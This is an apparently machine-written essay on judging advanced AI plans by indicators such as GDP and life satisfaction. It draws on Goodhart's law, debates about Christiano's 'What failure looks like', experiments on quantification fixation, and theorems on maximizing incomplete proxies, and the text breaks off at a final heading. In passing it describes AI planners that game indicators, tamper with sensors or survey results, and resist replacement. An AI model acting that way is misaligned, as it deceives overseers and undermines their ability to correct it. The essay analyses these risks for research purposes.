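# Judging AI plans by measured indicators when their outcomes cannot be understood

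## Why reviewers of AI plans might turn to measured indicators

An indicator is a number meant to show how well a society is doing, such as gross domestic product (GDP) per person or life expectancy. Governments have long used indicators to compare policies whose effects officials could also at least roughly imagine. AI systems that plan far better than people would make this harder, because the people approving a plan may be unable to picture the world it would produce, even though they could still read the indicators.

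Suppose that such a system, the planner, proposes to reorganize work, cities, schooling and family life in a country of fifty million people over thirty years. The proposal runs to millions of pages, and many of its central terms have no equivalent in any human language. The reviewer is a parliamentary commission that can approve or reject the plan before anyone carries it out. Its members ask what an ordinary day would be like for a forty-year-old, and they cannot understand the answers. They all understand the proposal's page of forecasts, in which GDP per person rises ninefold, life expectancy goes from 82 to 140, and average life satisfaction climbs from 6.8 to 9.1 out of 10.

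Reviewers could use many measured indicators. GDP, which comes from the national accounts, is the market value of what a country produces. Health statistics cover deaths, illness and years lived. Life expectancy, for example, is the average number of years a newborn would live if today's death rates at every age stayed the same. A composite index combines several indicators into one number using fixed weights, as the Human Development Index does with income, schooling and life expectancy. A dashboard shows indicators side by side without combining them. In life satisfaction surveys, people rate their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

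Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses in money. Health and survival have no market price, so analysts need special units for them. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life weighted from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health), so ten years at a weight of 0.5 count as five QALYs. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million.

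Any of these numbers becomes a proxy when a reviewer uses it in place of something nobody can measure directly, such as whether people in the reorganized country would have good lives.

### Separating the planner from the reviewer

The commission's one real protection is that nothing happens until it agrees. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed a general design of this kind, which he calls the open agency model. In older discussions of AI risk, a single agent holds its own goals, plans in private and then acts. Drexler separates these roles. People give goals as prompts to several generative models, which produce competing plans. Other systems criticize and compare the plans to help with the choice. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules, under independent monitoring. The roles stay separate even if very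 capable models fill all of them.

Smaller versions of this arrangement already exist. *Osprey* (2025) describes particle accelerator control software that writes a complete plan before calling any tool, so operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes at the machine. In *AgentClick* (2026), an agent drafts emails, plans or code and waits for a person's decision. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a similar split within individual agents, where one component generates candidate plans and a scorer, often the same model, prunes them.

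Accelerator operators and people checking their own email understand what they are looking at. Drexler's design also depends on reviewers understanding the plans, though he says in a footnote that humans may be able to interpret them "with caveats" and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. Rejecting such plans works against a planner that explains badly, but it is less clear what the commission should do if reviewers still can't understand a proposal that has been explained to them as well as possible.

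### Options outside the reviewer's concepts

Nobody can give a direct example of an option that humans could not have dreamed of. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI, instead uses an analogy that puts humans in the role of the AI and ants in the role of humans. The humans serve the ants by doing what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, and Conitzer writes short memoirs in these humans' voices.

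In one memoir, the humans feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near an ant colony, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release each animal beside a colony and spear it at once, because that feels best. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average the arrangement maximizes their satisfaction. An ant inspector who counted dead anteaters would report the highest total yet. The ants have no concept of a farm, and the humans could not explain one to them even afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, a result people could have foreseen.

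Another memoir shows how caution can do harm. The humans may study the world freely but may act only in ways the ants can recognize. They identify a deadly fungus and steer infected ants away from the colonies. But they may not develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse.

A reviewer who rejects every plan it cannot understand will also reject beneficial ones, such as the antifungal. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, expects that doctors will likewise turn down AI-recommended treatments that look wrong to them but work better, and will never learn what they missed. Avoiding such losses is a good reason to use indicators. Ants who could count their own dead would have had good grounds to accept the antifungal without understanding it. But if they had counted dead anteaters instead, they would have approved the farms,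 and with only an ant's concepts it may be hard to explain why one count is the better guide.

How well the analogy holds depends on how far AI's understanding exceeds human understanding. Conitzer allows that AI may understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, in which case people with enough help could still usefully weigh in. But he finds it hard to be confident that people could eventually understand everything important, since after a century they still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. Physicists accept quantum theory anyway because its predictions match their measurements. However, they can measure the quantities the theory is about, and the commission has no such measurement of a good life.

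### Christiano's argument and the debate about it

The best-known argument that advanced AI will push society towards measurable goals is in *What failure looks like* (2019) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under the heading "You get what you measure". Christiano argues that someone can use trial and error to find messages that persuade a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. He gives other examples of this contrast, including raising reported life satisfaction versus helping someone live a good life, and reducing reported crime versus preventing crime.

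The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it lets people try enormous numbers of strategies and keep whichever ones score well. Human deliberation then has less influence relative to this new kind of reasoning, and society's direction comes to depend on goals that can be scored. Here, "optimization pressure" means how hard and how widely a planner searches for ways to raise a number.

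People will try to direct trial and error toward what they care about by writing proxies for it, but under enough pressure the proxies stop tracking it. For example, a police force that must reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people notice these problems and fix the proxies. As the system grows more complex, the fixes become too hard for people to work out, so they too are left to trial and error and again serve something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they really do get richer for a time and the system is partly optimized to look prosperous.

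In the comments, Christiano wrote that he does not picture robots killing people at this stage, since developers could probably prevent that by building systems to do whatever leads to videos that people rate as acceptable. Once things have gone wrong, he wrote, "those videos still look fine", and to see the problem, people would have to engage with facts beyond human comprehension. So a commission that asked for footage of the future instead of GDP figures would not necessarily be safer. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that Christiano had earlier described AI systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most routes to corrupting sensors pass through stages with warning signs that a weaker AI could catch, so he expects such tampering to come late.

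Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, doubts the competitive pressure. He argues that large technology companies have huge cash reserves and governments can punish them, while police forces and bureaucracies barely respond to public opinion. He adds that a firm that maximizes short-term revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that grows sustainably. Christiano replied that even without more competition, his argument works as long as measurable goals become easier to achieve relative to others, so that whoever pursues them gains resources. Ngo also complained that such a large claim rested on half a blog post and one follow-up, Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). The complaint is fair because the 2019 post offers an argument with illustrations but no data.

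Ngo and Christiano came closest to identifying their central disagreement when they discussed which measurements matter. Ngo distinguishes the easily collected feedback that developers use to train a system from the much more laborious evaluation that society can carry out once the system is in use, with whole academic disciplines studying its effects. He thinks a system that never trained on the laborious measurements will not learn to game them. Christiano expects developers to work at doing well on those measurements too. He sees the two kinds of feedback as differing only in how much effort they take, and thinks both differ from what people really want, which nobody can define cleanly. Ngo's defence is weaker for the commission than in general, because the commission has to decide before there are effects to study. A planner that searches for plans the commission will approve is also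 searching for plans that score well on the commission's indicators, whether or not their outcomes are good.

Shulman, at the end of his exchange with Christiano, also doubted that a slow decline would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would immediately use it to build better-behaved AI and reverse most of the damage, but that if they had lost that ability, they would lose nearly everything. Christiano did not reply to that comment, but when Ngo later raised a similar question, he answered that people could keep working on the problem and keep failing, especially if change sped up so much that they had only a few years. Rohin Shah, commenting on the original post, was more hopeful and thought AI might strengthen human reasoning enough to solve the problem by default.

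Other critics hold that the threat reduces to power-seeking AI. They argue that people can fix mistakes in a proxy as long as they can replace the system that pursues it, as YouTube did when it changed a recommendation algorithm that had maximized clicks. Permanent harm would therefore require a system that resists replacement. Christiano has largely accepted this, writing that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in". He still sees a lesser harm, that people may fail to get AI's help with problems that give no quick feedback, such as improving government. His concession matters more for claims about human extinction than for the commission, which could approve a bad thirty-year plan on good numbers even if no system seeks power.

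### How indicators fail

An indicator can mislead a reviewer in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest way an indicator can fail is by leaving out something that matters. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, notes that it is easier to count the lines of code a programmer writes than to judge how well the code performs. A manager who goes by the count ignores quality. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a more alarming case, in which someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works as advertised and shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the AI would have told him. Indicators chosen in advance can miss a danger in the same way, because they cover only what someone thought to ask about.

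A link is broken when an indicator that used to move with what matters stops doing so. In an example from Manheim, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Students then ask questions for the sake of asking, including ones that get in the way of learning.

It is harder to notice when an indicator has lost its meaning, because the number can still be computed after it stops measuring anything comparable to what it measured before. For decades, a grandmaster's marks for a chess program's moves would have been a good measure of the program's strength. Manheim points out that such marks became meaningless once programs had overtaken the best humans. A grandmaster can still give a move seven out of ten, but the mark now mainly reflects how closely the move agrees with human judgment. Chess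 programs can still be compared by having them play each other, but there is no equivalent contest for comparing ways of life.

Tampering changes the reported number without changing what it measures. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes how British hospitals responded when they had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that managers used tricks such as putting trolleys in hallways and reclassifying them as "beds".

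The commission's forecast of 9.1 for life satisfaction could fail in any of these ways. People might be content in a society that had quietly given up something they would have wanted for their children. The planner might raise people's answers without improving their lives. After thirty years of change, a "9" might mean something no one today would recognize. The planner might also influence who answers the survey. More indicators would help with the first problem, and having independent people run the survey would help with the last, but neither would do much about a change in what the scale means.

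Several of these cases illustrate Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* presents this alongside Marilyn Strathern's later and more famous version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim distinguishes Goodhart's concern, a relationship that breaks down when the rules change, from that of the social scientist Donald Campbell, who studied how people exploit the metrics that others use to judge them. Both men described a tendency, and researchers have since formalized it to specify when it holds.

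The tendency has exceptions. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting-time targets in New Zealand's emergency departments, notes that the studies that found perverse effects from such targets also found real improvements. It also distinguishes measures from targets. To run safely, a hospital needs to know how long its patients wait, whether or not anyone sets a limit. A commission could likewise use life expectancy and satisfaction to monitor a country without distorting them much. But those numbers become targets once the commission uses them to approve plans and the planner can learn that it does.

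## Experiments on how people favour what can be counted

Whether reviewers would fall back on numbers is partly a psychological question. Psychologists have studied small, everyday versions of the commission's problem, in which people price second-hand dictionaries, choose hotels or rate their own happiness. In these experiments people lean towards whatever they find easy to judge. Numbers are often easy to judge, but not always.

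### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, describe attribute substitution, in which someone who faces a hard question answers an easier, related one instead, often without noticing. They expect this when the attribute being judged does not come readily to mind, a related one does, and slower, more careful thinking fails to catch the swap. A commission member who wonders whether people in the reorganized country would live well has no ready answer, but can see a life satisfaction forecast of 9.1. The member may become confident about people's lives after judging only the score. A commission that knowingly adopts life satisfaction as a proxy is in a better position, because it can still ask what the proxy leaves out.

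In the best-known illustration, *Priming and communication* (1988), Strack and colleagues asked 360 undergraduates about their dating and their satisfaction with life as a whole. According to a later summary by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, quoted by Econlib, when students rated their happiness first, their answers had almost no correlation with the number of dates they reported for the previous month. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. The students seem to have judged their whole lives partly by a count they had just produced. Strack and colleagues also found that students who took the two questions as belonging together were less likely to bring dating into the general answer, because people tend not to repeat themselves in conversation.

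Later evidence suggests that the effect is usually much smaller. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* draws on data from people who were asked about their life satisfaction repeatedly, both within a single interview and over as long as four years. Topics that came up earlier in an interview had only small effects on the final answer, and the position of the question made little difference. So 0.66 is a poor guide to how far a number moves a judgment in general. But people know their own lives well, and since commission members do not know the planned country in that way, their opinions of it may be easier to move.

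### Judging one option at a time

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered about $24 if it was the smaller dictionary and about $20 if it was the larger. That $24 versus $20 difference could plausibly have been chance, but the reversal between students who saw both dictionaries and those who saw only one was highly significant.

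Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, whereas everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. He calls an attribute evaluable if people can tell how good a given value is without comparing it with another option. People who judge an option alone rely on its evaluable attributes. Seeing two options side by side helps them judge the other attributes too, so they give those attributes more weight.

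The attribute that people neglected in the bookshop experiment was a number, so people must therefore understand a figure's scale before it can dominate their decision. Hsee tested this with CD players that differed in how many discs they held and in "total harmonic distortion", a measure of sound quality. Participants knew that lower distortion was better but had no idea whether 0.01% was high. Those who judged a single player paid more for the one that held more discs, while those who saw both paid more for the one with better sound. Hsee then added one sentence telling other participants that most players on the market had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. These participants preferred the player with better sound whether they judged one player or both.

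Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, worked out what a person needs to know to judge a number on its own. Someone who knows only that higher is better rates all values about the same. Someone who also knows a neutral point, such as the average, can roughly sort values into good and bad. Knowing the best and worst possible values allows finer judgments, and a given difference looks larger when the range is narrow. A test score of 610 seems further above 590 if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800.

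The commission's forecasts are easy to evaluate by this standard. The life satisfaction scale has a best and a worst value, and anyone can compare a life expectancy of 140 with today's 82. The members know of no scale for the daily life behind those figures. They also have only one plan to judge, like the student with one dictionary. They could compare the plan with the present, but that would mostly help them judge attributes they can recognize in both.

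Hsee (1998) found that people valued a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) describes a replication of three of the 1998 studies with 403 people. Those who judged one option at a time again preferred the option with less, by between about a third of a standard deviation and a full one. The replication gave weaker support to the unsurprising finding that people prefer the option with more when they can compare the two.

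Making the planner submit several plans, as Drexler's open agency model would, is only a partial remedy. Comparison helped the students because they already knew that more entries were better. If two plans differ in some feature of social life that no member understands, members who see both still won't know which version to want. Comparison can also exaggerate numerical gaps. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, part of a catalogue of replications, reports that people who compared sales of 80 and 160 books side by side overestimated how much happier the higher figure would make someone. They did not make this error about differences in kind. The catalogue records the replication's overall outcome as mixed.

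### Quantification fixation

Hsee's experiments do not settle whether people give more weight to a number than to words that carry the same information. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments on this question, with more than 23,000 participants. In the typical design, people chose between two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomly picked one attribute to present as a number and presented the other in words, symbols or bars. If the format made no difference, the same share of people would choose a given option whichever attribute was shown as a number.

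People instead moved towards the option that was stronger on the numerical attribute, a pattern that Chang and colleagues call quantification fixation. It appeared in 20 of the experiments, and the remaining one tested a rival explanation. For each main experiment, the table gives the share of people who chose one of the two options, first when its stronger attribute was shown as a number and then when its weaker attribute was.

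| Decision | Option | Stronger attribute as number | Weaker attribute as number | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated but dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Summer intern | Better at management than calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site | Better connected but less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion | Likelier to advance but also to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
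| Hiring, with a cash bonus | Better at maths than at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Real $1 donation, in person | Better finances but weaker culture score | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Public park | More beneficial but less efficient | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Real $1 donation, national US sample | Better finances but weaker culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The promotion experiment best separates a bias from a reasonable response to vague words, because participants had a key that translated every phrase into a percentage ("almost certain" meant 95%). They chose between two software engineers, each described by a chance of advancing and a chance of staying. When both chances were numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer who was more likely to advance. When both were phrases, 32.7% did, which is not a reliable difference. Mixing the two formats distorted the choices. The share rose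 to 44.2% when only the chance of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", or how easily people can judge the difference between two values. In the park experiment they replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward ones such as 51/68, and the 9-point shift towards the numerical attribute disappeared. The effect was larger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no reliable difference. The researchers found little support for some other explanations. For instance, a restaurant's cost seemed no more important when it was given as a number, and giving a price range instead of an exact price did not remove the effect.

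Fixation also occurred when people decided whether to book a hotel shown on its own. This fits Hsee's findings, because the scenario gave people the range of possible prices and ratings, which made the numbers evaluable. The commission's figures are evaluable too.

In the experiments, the words and bars carried nearly the same information as the numbers, so people had no good reason to give the numbers more weight. The commission, however, cannot understand most of what the plan offers besides numbers, so relying on the forecasts may be the most sensible thing it can do, especially since simple formulas often predict better than experts. The bias matters more for the parts of the plan that the members do understand. If they learn that adults in the reorganized country would rarely see their parents, the experiments give some reason to expect that they would give this less weight against a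 ninefold rise in GDP than they themselves would think right.

Whoever decides what to quantify also gains influence over the decision. In the hiring experiment, participants earned money according to how well the worker they chose did on a trivia quiz. Maths scores predicted quiz results better than scores on a game about judging angles. Participants who saw the angle scores as numbers relied on those scores more and earned 6% less than those who saw the maths scores as numbers, though they had received no false information. A planner that searches for proposals the commission will approve could therefore favour proposals that give a plan's strengths in round numbers and its weaknesses in prose.

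Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* relays advice that people who present choices, such as doctors, should stress how large an important factor is when they cannot quantify it. A doctor can do this for a patient's quality of life because they have seen other patients. In the commission's case, the planner may be the only one who knows how large the unquantified changes are.

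It is unclear how far these results apply to expert reviewers making decisions for a whole country. Many participants were online workers who earned 32 cents for a two-minute survey, and the choices with real consequences in the main experiments involved only small bonuses or a one-dollar donation. In a supplementary experiment, 236 social media users voted on which of two charities would receive $1,000, and the shift was similar in size but statistically less certain. The effect also persisted in another supplementary experiment that made people wait ten seconds to encourage careful thought. But participants chose alone, while a commission would have months to decide, along with staff and opponents who would point out what the forecasts omit. On the other hand, the effect was largest in the nationally representative sample, so it is not limited to online workers. The finding about comfort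 with numbers also gives no reason to expect economists and statisticians to be immune. Experts may know better what an indicator leaves out, but these experiments did not test that kind of knowledge.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for the gravest choices. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who find it distasteful to quantify a moral question may rely too little on numbers. A commission deciding the future of family life might react this way and reject a plan that would have saved many lives. The experiments tested choices about hotels, job candidates and parks, so they do not rule out this possibility.

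### Treating the measure as the goal

In the experiments described so far, participants made only one decision. Officials who work with an indicator for years face a further risk, which the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler call surrogation. For example, a company adopts a survey score to track customer satisfaction, and its managers come to act as if the score were the aim. Unlike managers who game the score for a bonus, they no longer notice that it differs from satisfaction.

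Choi, Hecht and Tayler studied this by putting people in the role of managers. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures of a goal than when it depended on one. In a 2013 paper, they found that people who had helped choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. The commission could apply both findings by using a dashboard of several indicators and writing down what it wants for the country before it sees any forecasts. But participants in these experiments could understand the goal behind the measures. Writing down "good lives" would help the members less if they could not recognize a good life in the world the plan describes.

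The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related change in people's own values, which he calls value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words, then enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason from that version instead. For example, someone may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about steps. Nguyen relies on argument and examples, and he accepts that simple targets can motivate people and make their choices clearer. But he objects that people who adopt a ready-made measure stop adjusting their values to their own lives and experience.

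Surrogation and value capture would make an indicator harder to correct. A commission that uses life satisfaction scores as evidence can notice when they become unreliable, because it still has at least a vague idea of what they were supposed to measure. Members who have come to value the score for its own sake would see nothing wrong with a plan that raised it to 9.1 by changing how people answer the survey.

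## Theorems on maximizing an incomplete measure of value

Suppose the commission avoids all these biases. Its members remember that their indicators leave things out, but they have nothing better to go by, so they approve whichever plan scores highest. The planner then searches for the highest score it can reach. Mathematics can partly determine what happens to the things the indicators omit, but the answer depends on a few assumptions that may or may not hold in a real society.

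### Running down what nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of features, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). People want more of every feature, so the state's true value u(s) rises with each one. The planner maximizes a proxy p that rises with only the first k features, where k is smaller than n. Every feature uses up resources, so only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the function c rises with every feature. Each feature sᵢ also cannot fall below a floor bᵢ.

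Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the planner raises the proxy as far as it will go and the world settles into a state z, every unmeasured feature ends up at its floor (zᵢ = bᵢ for every i greater than k). If one were still above its floor, the planner could lower it a little, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and spend those resources on a measured feature. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum in z.

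This does not require a hostile planner, because any planner can raise its score by cutting things that use resources without adding to the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they build their proxy from revenue and engagement alone. As the system maximizes the proxy, total value rises for a while and then drops below where it started. The same happens when the proxy is built from any other pair of the four features.

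The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every feature uses up resources. Friendship, for instance, may make people more productive, in which case a planner that maximized GDP would keep as much friendship as production required but would have no reason to keep more. This would weaken the conclusion but not reverse it.

### Happiness and beauty

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the trade-offs with a world that has only two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow only combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either feature takes twice the resources of the one before. True value is x + y. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

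Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty and the planner maximizes x alone. It ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The table shows one route it might take from a world with 3 of each, first using up spare resources and then giving up beauty.

| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
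| One unit of beauty gone | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| No beauty left | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Happiness, the proxy, rises at every stage, so a reviewer who looks only at it sees steady progress. True value rises at first, then falls back to its starting level and keeps falling. Each further unit of beauty given up also adds less happiness, and the last adds less than 0.08 units.

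But if the world starts with only 2 of each feature, its initial value is 4. The planner still ends in the same place, with a value of 4.25, which is slightly better than doing nothing. Neth uses this case to criticize Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account of when maximizing a proxy does serious harm.

Their account relies on a condition called compactness. For any level of value, the set of states that are within the resource limit and at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an unmeasured feature has a low enough floor.

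That proviso is needed because compactness alone does not guarantee that anything gets worse. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet a world that starts with 2 of each ends up better, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any value function with a lower limit, although maximizing a proxy can still do great harm when the worst possible world is only finitely bad.

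He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has at least one unmeasured feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy can then never lead to the best outcome. Minimal Balance holds in the example because the best world contains 3.32 of beauty. Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. If today's world has 3 of each feature, it meets this condition, since it is worth 6 and no feasible world without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The condition fails if today's world has 2 of each.

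Actual Balance is the more useful condition for the commission, which can always reject the plan and keep roughly what the country has now. The commission needs to know whether the indicators miss anything so important that no amount of wealth, health or reported satisfaction could make up for losing it entirely. Many people would say this of political freedom or close relationships. Whether the condition holds also depends on how good the present is. A country where a third of children die might gain from even a crude maximization of life expectancy, much as the poorer of Neth's two worlds gains a little. A comfortable country has more to lose.

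Actual Balance requires only that people can rank some states as better than others, and the ranking may have gaps, so it applies even if value cannot be expressed as a number. Neth also shows that the theorem about floors covers proxies that are not valuable in themselves. GDP is such a proxy if what matters is something that has merely tended to rise with it. A planner that maximizes GDP will cut the valuable thing as soon as doing so frees resources for production, and the correlation disappears.

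### Proxies that are almost right

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies ignore some features completely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can be unsafe even if it agrees with human values about nearly everything. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximizing it with ever greater power reduces true value to its lowest possible level.

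Their simplest model has N possible states, each of which people value on a scale from 0 to 1. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists once proxies are allowed to disagree with human values in a single state, a share of 1/N. This proxy matches human values everywhere except in the worst state, which it rates as the best. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must misjudge all of those as well, so people can tolerate more error when they regard more states as perfect.

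Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Switch settings | Human value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The mistake is easy to spot among four settings. But a junction with twenty switches has more than a million settings, and a proxy could match human values on all of them except one, which causes a crash but gets the highest score. Inspectors who tested a few thousand settings at random would almost certainly miss it, while a system that searched for the highest score would choose it. A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety under strong optimization.

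The result also holds for a world that varies continuously. However rarely and slightly the proxy normally differs from human values, it can still have a narrow spike at the worst possible state. Even a proxy that includes every feature people care about can fail if it weighs them wrongly, and a composite index carries the same risk. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. That outcome is still efficient, meaning that nobody could improve one feature without giving up some of another.

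These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to adopt one. Cross and colleagues expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned if they had to agree closely with human values. Nobody would design an index that gave its top score to a train crash. For the commission, though, the errors are unlikely to be random. Statisticians have compared indicators with people's lives only in societies that have existed, so any disagreements between the two will tend to be in unfamiliar futures, where the planner is searching.

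### How the connection breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which choosing by a proxy can break the proxy's connection with the goal. In the simplest, called regressional, the score is partly luck, so the option with the highest score has probably been lucky and tends to be less good than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest of the four to correct, since people who know how noisy a score is can discount high values.

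In the extremal variant, the search goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed the connection. A wind gauge may work well up to the speeds it was built for but read too low in a storm. Forecasts of a ninefold rise in GDP and a life expectancy of 140 are far outside anything on record, so the past correlations between these indicators and good lives may not hold.

The causal variant occurs when acting on a connection changes it. Someone who uses wind measurements to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, someone with other goals exploits the measure. According to a well-known and possibly untrue story, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A planner with its own goals could similarly exploit the commission's indicators.

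### When errors are heavy-tailed

The severity of the regressional variant, which seems only to make the chosen plan less good than its score, depends on how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as adult height, extreme values are very rare, and nobody is three times as tall as average. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution such as wealth, where some people own many thousands of times as much as a typical person.

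In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it, and ask how good the highest-scoring options are. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve, a very high score is unlikely to come from error alone, so stricter selection keeps finding better options. The correlation between M and G among the top options falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

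Heavy-tailed errors behave differently, because a single enormous error can raise a mediocre plan's score above that of every good one. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is heavy-tailed, as wealth is, the true quality of the selected options first rises with stricter selection, then falls until it is no better than that of an option picked at random. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, maximizing the score continues to work well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case where the error depends on the goal and has the heaviest tail among the worst options. The expected true value of the selected options then falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

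They derive from this a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, which most social scientists would consider excellent, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For bell-curve errors, by contrast, their approximation implies that a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to safely pick the best of about fifty billion options. The limits for heavy tails are not universal, since in another of their cases harm began only under far stricter selection.

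In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 algorithms for recommending content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimated this habit-forming effect, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 for real satisfaction, while the highest score available was 56,539. This suggests how a large error can arise when a plan changes the people it affects, as the plan before the commission certainly would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present the result as evidence about actual websites.

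It is hard to know which case the commission is in. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from these results that nobody can measure the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. This argument is strong. They also consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but that is a judgement, since the theorems cover only particular kinds of distribution. The little direct evidence on AI systems is more reassuring. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the learned scores that developers use to train language models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future scores may differ.

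### How soon and how often

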